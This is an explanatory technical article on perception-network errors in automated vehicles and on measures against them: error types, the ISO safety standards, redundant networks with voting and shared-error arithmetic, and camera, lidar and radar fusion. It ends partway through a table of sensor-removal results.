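# Hedging Against Perception-Network Errors in Automated Vehicles: Methods, Standards and Regulations

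## Perception networks, their errors and what hedging means

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, without a supervising driver. It needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings, including the path of the road, the stationary and moving objects on it, and the requirements posted on signs. Deep neural networks, called perception networks in this role, now produce much of that description from camera, lidar and radar data. These networks make errors, and training cannot remove all of them, so engineers add other components and driving rules to keep errors from causing dangerous vehicle behaviour. Each such component or rule is a hedging measure, or hedge.

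### From sensor data to a braking decision

A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points with measured distances. This data doesn't label objects such as pedestrians, so the network has to infer them. Each of its layers combines the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer outputs the prediction. For an object detector, this is a list of detections, each with a box (flat in an image, three-dimensional in a lidar scan), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

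The strengths of the connections between layers, the weights, come from training. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, set out the usual procedure. Developers record a dataset of N examples, each pairing a sensor input x with an annotation y, typically a box that a person drew by hand. An optimiser then adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss

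$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which grows whenever the network gives a low probability to the correct annotation. The network picks up correlations between pixel patterns and annotations this way. Nobody ever gives it a definition of a pedestrian.

To predict the class, the last layer computes one raw score per class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives shares that add up to one. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and background become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Detectors tend to propose several overlapping boxes for one object, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes those that overlap it. The detector then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Lowering this threshold makes the detector miss fewer real objects but report more phantom ones.

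The list is passed to a tracker, which links boxes from one moment to the next and estimates speeds, and then to the planner, which chooses a path and a speed for the steering and brakes to carry out. In this modular design, the planner's only access to the street is through the list, so a pedestrian missing from it has no effect on the planned speed.

### The main errors

A missed object, or false negative, is a real object for which the network outputs no box. If a car is following another on a motorway and the network loses the car ahead, the ADS keeps its speed while the gap closes. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), misses caused the highest collision rates in this scenario, because speeds were high and little time remained to react. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes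 missed objects from blind regions. Improving the network does not help with a blind region, because the sensors' positions on the vehicle leave that whole area uncovered.

In a false detection, or false positive, the list includes an object that is not on the street. In an example from the standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The main danger is a rear-end collision, because drivers behind have no reason to expect the braking.

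The network can also detect an object but misclassify it. Electric scooters arrived after many detection datasets were complete, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) notes that a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. If the planner then uses walking pace to predict a rider's motion, it will miscalculate when the rider reaches the crossing. Classifying a person as road is far worse than classifying a bus as a truck, yet the standard training loss does not distinguish between the two errors.

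Position errors can make a car brake too late or too early. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop. If the network places a pedestrian 4 metres too far away, and the planner brakes at the last moment its data allow, the car reaches the pedestrian at roughly 25 km/h. If the network places the pedestrian too close, the car brakes too early. The 2025 simulations produced both effects, most strongly on curved roads.

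Detections can also flicker, with an object appearing in one frame, vanishing in the next and then returning, although the scene has barely changed. When the simulated detections flickered like this, the car's braking oscillated in 52.4% of runs, meaning the car repeatedly switched between speeding up and slowing down by more than 2 m/s² within 1.5 seconds. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, averaged 2.7 times its normal value. These results show that individually small errors can add up to bad driving, but they come from one simulated controller under deliberately disturbed perception and don't measure how often flicker affects real cars.

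Finally, the confidence score can be wrong. Networks with softmax outputs tend to be overconfident, and Willers and colleagues point to a proof that a common type of network can produce arbitrarily high scores for inputs far from its training data. The arithmetic above suggests how this happens, since doubling the raw scores to 8, 4 and 0 raises the top share from 0.867 to 0.982, whatever the object is. Because the shares must add up to one, an overturned trailer that fits none of the classes is still assigned to one of them. If the network rates it as background at 0.98, the car drives on without slowing. This error also disables other defences, because emergency manoeuvres and switches to another sensor often depend on a low score.

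Most errors do little harm. As Willers and colleagues observe, a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away poses no immediate danger, though common test metrics count that miss the same as one directly in front of the bumper. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores each phantom object by how much speed the car would lose by reacting to it, and each missed object by the hardest braking it would require. On two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for being critical. The percentage depends on the thresholds. Kaul and colleagues propose the scores for finding bad cases in recordings, and do not claim that they replace tests in which the car reacts to its own errors. An average error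 rate gives little information about the critical errors, which are the ones a hedge has to catch.

### From a snowfall to a hazard

Safety engineers describe the path from a network's weakness to an accident as a chain, using vocabulary from ISO 21448. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview for the car-parts supplier Continental, uses snow as its example.

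The snow is the triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the scene that starts the chain of events. It can lead to harm only if the system also has a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of a correctly built system. Here that limit is poor generalisation. The training images showed mostly dry streets, and the network handles a pale coat against a white verge badly. The snow and this limit together produce an output insufficiency, which is the missing box for the pedestrian. The ADS holds its speed, which is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and the hazard is the potential for harm that this creates. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether the pedestrian steps into the road and whether a person on board can still intervene.

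An error at one step in the chain does not always lead to an error at the next. Abrecht and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a network misclassifies an unfamiliar sign that requires drivers to stop as another sign that also requires stopping. The output is wrong, but the car still stops. They also warn against inferring the cause of an error from the output alone, because quite different triggers can produce the same missed sign, and each may need its own remedy.

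The most useful distinction in ISO 21448 for hedging is between single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies. A single-point insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour once something triggers it, while a multiple-point insufficiency does so only in combination with a weakness in another element. Much of hedging consists of converting single-point insufficiencies into multiple-point ones. If the camera network is the only source of information about pedestrians, for example, its poor performance in snow is a single-point insufficiency. If a radar can detect the same pedestrians, that weakness becomes multiple-point, because both must miss a pedestrian before the car drives on.

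Zoox, which operates driverless taxis, described one incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty vehicles encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which had not been marked off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was injured. The filing describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, so it is unclear how much of the failure lay in a perception network and how much in the planning that followed. In either case, the smoke was what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition.

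### Why more training does not remove the problem

More training does help. Zoox released an update on 15 July, less than four weeks after the incident, that improved the detection of smoke. But the improvement came only after the incident, and there are very many other rare situations, some of them dangerous. If a situation occurs once in a million kilometres, collecting a thousand examples takes a billion kilometres of driving. Staging the scenes or generating them by computer is quicker, but somebody has to think of them first. Willers and colleagues add that a network responds to pixel values and has no access to the meaning of a scene, so a situation can be rare for the network but look ordinary to the engineers who choose the test cases.

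A more recent example, from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, involved a sequence of events that few people would have thought to include in training scenes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

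Conditions also shift after training ends. Seasons change, sensors age, manufacturers release cars with new shapes, and scooters appear on the roads. Even a network that matched these conditions perfectly at release would match them a little less each year.

Perception networks also lack a complete specification. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, outfit and light, so developers train a neural network from examples instead. Without a complete specification, no test can show that the network does everything it should. Two networks can reach the same score on the same test data and still fail in completely different situations.

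Willers and colleagues, all at the supplier Bosch, turned such problems into a list of nine "safety concerns" in 2020. Besides rare situations, shift over time and unreliable confidence, it named:

- training data that represent the real world poorly
- behaviour that people cannot explain
- brittleness, meaning large changes of output after small changes of input
- test data too similar to the training data
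- poor labels
- metrics that ignore safety

Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, later refined the nine into fourteen and grouped them by origin: the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation.

How much training can reduce errors depends on their cause. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) divides the causes into "nurture" and "nature". Nurture includes biased data and careless labels, which better data can often fix. Nature covers properties of the networks themselves, such as their lack of causal reasoning, which are much harder to fix. Abrecht and colleagues mention that training a network to withstand manipulated images may lower its accuracy on normal ones.

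### Three standards for three kinds of trouble

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the relevant standards. Its current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random chip failure or a programming mistake. It is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as specified. It therefore covers a corrupted memory cell that deletes a pedestrian's bounding box, but does not easily cover an intact network that never produced the box.

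ISO 26262 also introduced the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D, with D the strictest, that determines which requirements and safety measures a function needs. Engineers derive it for each hazard from three judgements: how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well a driver could still control the outcome. Pavlitska and colleagues applied this method to perception networks in vehicles that mostly or entirely drive themselves. They assumed that failing to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions would cause fatal injuries. They gave late output the worst controllability rating because no driver could take over in time, and false obstacles a somewhat better one because a driver might regain control. These ratings are expert judgements, not based on measured failure rates. In driverless vehicles, there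 is no driver to improve the controllability rating.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills the gap that ISO 26262 leaves. It concerns systems that work as designed but are still dangerous because the design or the technology has limits. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies. The snow example falls entirely under this standard. The standard relies heavily on the operational design domain (ODD), which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". An ODD may limit roads, speeds, weather or time of day. A manufacturer can exclude snow from the ODD, but the vehicle then needs some way to recognise that snow is falling.

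Neither standard was written specifically for machine learning. A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024. It addresses the risk that errors in AI components, including trained models, make the vehicle behave unsafely. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a preliminary form of standard. ISO is preparing a full series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

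### The word "hedging"

None of these documents uses the term "hedging". It entered the subject through the German word *Absicherung*, which means both safeguarding something and hedging a financial position. German engineers use *Absicherung* for all the work of making a system safe, as in KI Absicherung, a research project on AI for automated driving. Among English-language standards, ISO 26262 refers to "safety measures", and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on "architectural and development measures".

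The financial sense of hedging fits perception networks fairly well. An investor who hedges accepts that the main position may lose money and buys a second one to limit the loss. Engineers likewise expect the network to be wrong sometimes, and they accept extra sensors, more computing time or some needless braking to limit the harm.

*Absicherung* is broader than that, since it also takes in work on the network before release. Schwalbe separates measures during creation, such as choosing better training data or changing the training objective, from measures at system level that detect and handle errors while the vehicle drives. Better training makes errors rarer. A measure that acts on the road has to cope with the errors that remain. The line is not perfectly clean, because a network that reports its own uncertainty must learn to do so in training and is useful only later, at the wheel.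 Hedges that act during driving come in five kinds:

- redundant networks that process the same scene and whose outputs the system compares or puts to a vote
- different sensors, such as camera, radar and lidar, whose weaknesses differ
- enlarged detections, which add a margin around each box to allow for errors of position
- runtime monitors, which judge whether a network's input or output deserves trust
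- independent checkers, simpler components that can overrule the main system and start a fallback such as slowing down or stopping

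## Redundant networks, voting and the problem of shared errors

The simplest of these hedges is to run a second network on the same camera image. Each network then forms a channel, a complete path from sensor data to an output that the system can compare or combine with another channel's. If one channel misses a pedestrian, the other may still detect them.

Engineers build such channels in several ways. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights so that they make slightly different mistakes. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) proposes combining networks of different designs, or giving one network different inputs, such as images from neighbouring cameras. A vehicle can also run a single network on successive video frames.

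The name "N-version" comes from N-version programming, a method in conventional software in which several teams write a program from the same requirements and the computer runs all the versions. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) traces the method to a 1985 paper by Avizienis. The hope was that different teams would make different mistakes. According to *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this and found that separately written programs can fail together. Neural networks also fail together, and how often they do largely determines how much a second network helps.

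### Voting rules

Before detectors can vote, the system has to work out which of their boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, group boxes that have the same class and a large enough intersection over union (IoU):

$$IoU(b_1, b_2) = \frac{area(b_1 \cap b_2)}{area(b_1 \cup b_2)}$$

They set the overlap threshold at 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach this value when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, that is only 17 centimetres, so two networks can both detect the person and still have their votes counted for two different objects.

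Let p be the probability that a channel misses a real object, and q the probability that it reports an object where there is none. Assume for now that the channels err independently. If the system accepts every object that either of two channels detects, it misses an object only when both channels miss it, which has probability p². But a false detection by either channel is now enough to cause a false alarm, so the false-alarm probability rises to 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², or about 2q when q is small. If the system instead requires both channels to agree, the false-alarm probability falls to q², but the probability of a miss rises to 2p − p².

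Two-out-of-three voting misses an object if exactly two channels miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The same formula gives its false alarm rate, with q in place of p. The table assumes that each channel misses 1 object in 1,000 and raises a false alarm at 1 empty place in 1,000.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses per million | False alarms per million |
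|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | p | q | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | p² | 2q − q² | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two | 2p − p² | q² | 1,999 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3p² − 2p³ | 3q² − 2q³ | 3 | 3 |
| Any of three | p³ | 3q − 3q² + q³ | 0.001 | 2,997 |

Lowering a single network's confidence threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Accepting detections from either of two channels is in theory a much better trade, since misses fall a thousandfold while false alarms only double. Whether the doubling is tolerable depends on how the car responds to a detection. Easing off the accelerator for a phantom object does little harm, but emergency braking on a motorway can be dangerous. Two-out-of-three voting lowers both kinds of error but requires a third network.

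For traffic signs, the networks vote on a class. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compared several voting methods using three networks of different design. Majority voting picks the class that more than half of the networks predict, and gives no output if all three disagree. Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each class and picks the highest total. This uses more information, but it gives an overconfident network a lot of influence. Suppose two networks each assign 0.55 to "limit 20" and 0.45 to "limit 70", and the third assigns 0.05 to "limit 20" and 0.95 to "limit 70". Majority voting then outputs "limit 20", while soft voting outputs "limit 70" by 1.85 to 1.15.

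Gao and colleagues also weighted each network according to the risk of its typical mistakes, calculated as probability times severity. Reading a 20 speed limit as 70 therefore counts for far more than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. When they deliberately altered images to cause errors, the weighted soft vote was more robust than the single networks.

A system can also decline to decide. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, let the voter skip a decision when two networks disagree, and found that two networks can then be more reliable than three. The formulas make this less surprising. Two networks that must agree produce a wrong answer only if both are wrong, with probability p² at most, while two-out-of-three voting fails about three times as often. But this comparison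 doesn't count a skipped decision as a failure, and a moving car can't skip many in a row. (Disagreement is also useful as a warning of an uncertain input, which is a job for runtime monitors.)

Voting works best against damage to a single network, such as a memory error that corrupts its weights, because the other networks are unaffected. Wen and colleagues also periodically restart the networks from a safe copy so that damage doesn't accumulate until it affects a majority.

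### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

All the figures in the table depend on independence. Two networks that process the same image share its glare, its fog and its parked van in front of the pedestrian. They often share training data too. Reliability engineers call a cause that makes several channels fail at once a common cause, and a standard way to account for it is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's misses has a common cause that makes the other channel miss as well, and that the remaining misses are independent:

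$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

Two channels that each miss 1 object in 1,000 would both miss 1 object in a million if their errors were independent. If 5% of each channel's misses come from causes that affect both channels (β = 5%), those causes produce 50 joint misses per million objects, and the independent misses produce another 0.9. The total is about 51 per million, roughly 50 times the rate for fully independent channels.

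In this model, lowering β matters most, and some other obvious remedies achieve little. If the common cause also affects a third channel, adding that channel reduces the independent part to less than one in a billion but leaves the 50 common-cause misses per million unchanged. Making both networks ten times better reduces joint misses tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if their errors were independent.

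Networks can share errors without an identifiable cause such as glare, because some objects are harder to detect than others. Suppose a network misses 1 in 10,000 of the 99% of pedestrians who are easy to detect, and 9% of the 1% who are hard to detect. Its overall miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. If a second network has the same rates, and the two err independently on each pedestrian, both networks miss the same 81 or so pedestrians per million, because most of their misses fall within the same small group. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes two statistical models for redundant sensors, a binomial model for independent errors and a beta-binomial model for dependent ones. The beta-binomial model captures this kind of variation by letting the error probability vary from case to case.

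For three networks, Wen and colleagues quote an older formula for the failure rate of two-out-of-three voting, in which α is the share of one network's errors that another network also makes:

$$F = 3\alpha p(1-\alpha) + \alpha^2 p$$

With p at 1 in 1,000 and α at 5%, F is 145 per million instead of 3. At α = 0.5, F equals p, so voting gives no benefit, and at somewhat higher values three networks do worse than one. This result assumes that all three networks fail together with probability α²p. If every shared error affected all three, as in the beta-factor model, F would be about αp and voting would still help a little. A designer therefore needs to know how often pairs of networks fail together and whether all three fail on the same inputs.

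### Repetition over successive frames

Running one network on successive frames provides redundancy without extra computation, because the car does this anyway. If its misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in each frame would miss the same pedestrian ten times in a row with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

This figure is far too low, because a person who is half hidden by a parked car in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detection models on pedestrians who were between 0% and 99% hidden, and found that detection got worse as less of the person was visible. Suppose the detector's miss rate per frame is 1% for 95% of pedestrians and 81% for the other 5%, who are hidden or look unusual. The average miss rate per frame is still 5%,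 but the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is now about 0.05 × 0.81¹⁰, or 6 in 1,000. That is some 60 billion times the figure that assumes errors are independent between frames.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) makes the rough assumption that frames are strongly correlated until the car has moved a metre, and that little correlation is left after 10 metres. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves less than 5 metres in ten frames, so by this rule of thumb those frames don't add even one fully independent observation.

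Repetition works much better against brief errors, such as flickering detections. A tracker can keep an object on its list when the detector misses it for a frame or two. It can also wait for several detections before accepting a new object, which filters out brief false detections but means the car travels further before the tracker accepts a real object. If the tracker requires three detections in a row at ten frames a second, it accepts the object 0.2 seconds after the first one, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled almost 3 metres.

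### How often networks fail together

Researchers often measure shared errors with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of inputs that two networks both get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. It is 0 if the networks share no errors and 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs.

Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 small networks on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They measured overlap as the share of images misclassified by at least one of two networks that both misclassified. When they retrained their smallest network from a different random start, the overlap was 0.70, compared with the 0.41 expected from independent errors at that network's high error rate. Networks with different designs also shared many errors. The largest versions of a plain convolutional network and of MobileNetV2,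 a design meant for phones, had an overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.16 if their errors were independent. Their error rates were 25% and 30%, so MobileNetV2 also misclassified about 80% of the images that the better network got wrong.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten network designs on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. The average overlap in errors between two networks was 0.47, rising to 0.54 among the four most accurate. Of the pixels that at least one network got wrong, 30% were missed by seven or more. In one run, all ten networks failed on the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of them from two classes. This pattern is unfavourable for voting because a majority vote cannot correct errors that most of the networks share.

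Both studies concern classification, where each input has one correct class. For object detection, Nagao and Machida ran seven detectors on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. For each image, they counted every real object and every false box, then worked out what share all the detectors got wrong and what share at least one got wrong. Dividing these figures gives an approximate overlap for each pair:

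| Detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 0.63 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 0.35 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 27.1% | 0.29 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 0.22 |

Independent errors would give an overlap of about 0.10 for each of these pairs. The two YOLO detectors, from the same family, have by far the most overlap. YOLOv8n alone was wrong in 19.4% of cases. In the best case, adding the newer YOLO detector removed only a quarter of those errors, while adding FCOS removed more than half. When five detectors of different designs were combined in sequence, the share that all of them got wrong fell to 4.4%.

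These percentages may understate how often the detectors miss the same objects, because they combine missed objects with false boxes. A false box from one detector counts as an error that the others avoided. Adding a detector also adds its false boxes to the total, which lowers the shared percentage even if the new detector finds no additional pedestrians.

Voting can also fail to correct an error that some detector avoids, because voting doesn't identify which detector is right. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output with mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed objects and false boxes. The best single detector, RetinaNet, reached 0.588. All five together reached 0.563 if any detection counted, 0.559 by majority and 0.410 if all had to agree. Four detectors with majority voting did best in that sequence, at 0.609. That is a small gain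 over RetinaNet for four times as many networks, though mAP doesn't reflect how dangerous each error is.

None of these measurements comes from production detectors on real roads, but there is evidence that detectors trained on real street images share weaknesses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several pedestrian detectors and found that all of them missed people standing with their legs together significantly more often. The detectors performed worst when something hid the lower body. People seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, were harder to detect than people seen from the front or back. The results don't show that the detectors missed the same individuals, but they identify the kind of hard-to-detect group that makes joint misses common.

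Small differences between overlap figures mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that a related measure of how similarly two classifiers behave is too noisy to distinguish reliably between models. The gap between 0.63 and 0.22 in the table is large, but the ranking of 0.35 above 0.29 may not hold for another set of scenes.

### Which kinds of diversity help

Diversity means building redundant channels differently so that they are less likely to fail together. The most systematic comparison is still *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), which covers 82 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest when the pair differed only in their random starting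 weights. Ordered from smallest to largest increase, it was higher when they differed in training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset.

Combining ResNet-50 with ALIGN, a model that learned by matching images with text from the web, raised accuracy to 83.4%, from 76.5% for ResNet-50 alone and 75.5% for ALIGN alone. In the same study, CLIP, another model trained on images and text from the web, was better than ResNet-50 at classifying human-made objects but worse at classifying nature.

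Gottschalk and colleagues got a more discouraging result. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights on small academic datasets, including handwritten characters, and even their most diverse networks failed with a correlation close to 0.60. For two channels with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

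If a correlation of 0.60 also applied to detectors that each miss 1 object in 1,000, both would miss the same object about 600 times per million, so the second network would remove only 40% of the first one's misses. Nobody knows whether the correlation would be the same at such low error rates, so this is only an illustration.

The two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Splitting one collection of images into separate training sets gives each network different examples of the same kinds of scene, with the same gaps, whereas ALIGN's data came from a different source. If a collection contains no overturned trailers, or its labelling rules treat scooter riders as pedestrians, every network trained on it inherits the problem, whatever its architecture. Splitting also leaves each network with less training data. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025)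 notes that resampling the training data often harms deep networks, though it works well for older kinds of model.

Another approach is to train the networks to disagree, by adding a term to the loss that penalises shared errors. Gottschalk and colleagues brought the average correlation down to zero this way, but the individual networks got worse. A network can lower the correlation by making new errors of its own, which doesn't help it detect any pedestrian that the other network misses. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) likewise found that training for diversity mostly brings small gains in accuracy unless the differences come from extra data. Gottschalk and colleagues had more success feeding the networks different views of a three-dimensional shape, as a stand-in for different sensors, but the networks' errors were still far from independent.

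For a car, a different architecture is useful and easy to obtain, but independently collected data is probably more useful. Neither justifies setting β to zero in a safety calculation. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends that developers use experimental data on the correlation of failures where they can. They have to measure that correlation on the networks that will run in the car. Alnemari and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.35 between the smallest and largest versions of one design, partly because their accuracy differed so much. Tests on a large network are therefore a poor guide to which inputs its compressed version will miss.

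### The computing cost

Running M separate networks takes roughly M times the computation, both in training and in the car. Suppose one detector needs 30 milliseconds per image, which just keeps up with a camera at 30 frames a second. Running three such detectors in turn on the same processor takes 90 milliseconds, so the system has to drop frames, and at 50 km/h the car travels an extra 0.8 metres before the vote is complete. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but takes about three times the processing capacity and more power. If the detectors share a chip or a power supply, the shared part becomes another common cause of failure.

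Some ensembles save computation by sharing most of their weights among their members, but this can remove the differences that make an ensemble useful. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested one such design on CIFAR-10, a simpler relative of CIFAR-100, and found that it behaved more like one network than several.

A second network need not be as accurate as the first. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a model that was 82.9% accurate with others that reached at most 77.4% on their own, and the combination reached 86.7%. The second detector could therefore be smaller and faster, provided its errors differ from those of the first. Its training data may then be the larger expense, since a separately collected dataset needs its own recording drives and labels.

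## Combining cameras, radar and lidar

A radar or lidar measures something different from a camera, so adding one should leave the two channels with a smaller share of errors in common than adding a second network on the same camera image would. How much it helps depends on whether the sensors fail in different conditions and whether the software keeps their outputs separate long enough to compare them.

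### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. A perception network can use this to read signs and tell cyclists from pedestrians, but it has to estimate distance because a single image does not measure it directly.

A lidar sends out pulses of infrared light and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. A radar does much the same with radio waves about 4 millimetres long. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, from the shift this motion causes in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect). But radar measures direction coarsely. At a distance of 50 metres, a radar that can only separate directions at least 1.5 degrees apart can merge two people standing 1.3 metres apart into one echo.

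Wavelength explains much of the difference between lidar and radar performance in fog. A typical fog droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is larger than the wavelength of lidar light but hundreds of times smaller than that of radar. The droplets therefore scatter lidar light, while radar waves pass through with little loss.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
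| Darkness | Loses detail beyond the headlights | Works normally | Works normally |
| Glare | Parts of the image wash out | Sunlight adds some noise | Works normally |
| Fog | Contrast drops quickly | Shorter range, false points from droplets | Small loss |
| Rain and snow | Drops or slush hide part of the view | Weaker echoes, and snow can cover the sensor | Usually a small loss |
| Low reflectivity | Dark clothing at night is hard to see | Black or mirror-like surfaces return few points | People, wood and plastic return weak echoes |
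| Stationary objects | No special difficulty | No special difficulty | Hard to separate from bridges, signs and drain covers |

The last row matters because a stopped car and the bridge above it approach a moving vehicle at the same speed. A conventional radar measures height poorly or not at all, so it can't easily tell them apart. Many driver-assistance systems therefore ignore stationary echoes unless another sensor confirms them, which prevents needless braking under bridges but can also make them miss a stopped car. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed.

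Bad weather can degrade radar, although *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) calls it inherently resilient to poor visibility. *RAF* (2026) points out that both lidar and 4D radar receive fewer reflections in bad weather, so some objects produce few points or none. Heavy snow can also cover several sensors at once, making it a common cause of failure even for sensors that work on different physical principles.

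### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Early fusion combines the measurements before a network interprets them. The software calculates where each lidar point falls in the camera image and attaches the colour of that pixel to the point. One network then processes the coloured points. This loses little information but depends on exact alignment. If the camera image is 50 milliseconds older than the lidar scan, a car at 50 km/h has moved 0.7 metres in between, and some points get their colour from the wrong object.

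In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own set of network layers, called an encoder, that turns its data into features, the numbers the network uses internally to represent what it has detected. BEVFusion, a widely used baseline design, projects the camera and lidar features onto a shared overhead map of the surroundings. It stacks the two sets of features at each location, and further layers turn the stack into a single list of objects.

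Late fusion runs a complete network for each sensor. The camera network produces one list of objects and the lidar network another. The software then matches objects across the lists by position and applies a rule, such as accepting any object that appears on either list.

Late fusion loses some weak evidence. Suppose both networks discard detections below a confidence of 0.5, and a distant pedestrian scores 0.4 on each. The pedestrian then appears in neither network's output, whereas a feature-level network could have combined the two weak signals into a detection. This is one reason feature-level fusion does well on benchmarks.

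Late fusion is the better hedge, though, because only late fusion gives the system two complete channels to compare, whereas a single network fed by two sensors is one channel. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how features from a faulty sensor can "leak" into the shared map and distort the input to the final layers. The map still contains the working sensor's features, but those layers were trained to process them together with healthy features from the other sensor.

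Some newer networks reduce the problem by giving each sensor a weight that can vary across the map. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) does this for camera, lidar and 4D radar, so that radar gets most of the weight when snow obscures the others. This makes the network more robust, but the same final layers still produce every detection, and an error in those layers affects how the network interprets data from all three sensors.

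Separate networks can still share errors if data from one sensor is used to train another sensor's network. Paek and Kong note that developers often use lidar as the reference for labelling other sensors' data, and they used lidar measurements to train their own camera encoder to estimate distance. If the lidar misses an object during labelling, the camera network may learn to ignore such objects too. A vehicle can also run a fused network for its accuracy and check it with a separate single-sensor channel, but this requires more computation.

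### Experiments that remove or corrupt a sensor

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of losing a whole sensor type. The tests used nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. The table shows mAP, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | Both sensor types | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
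| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
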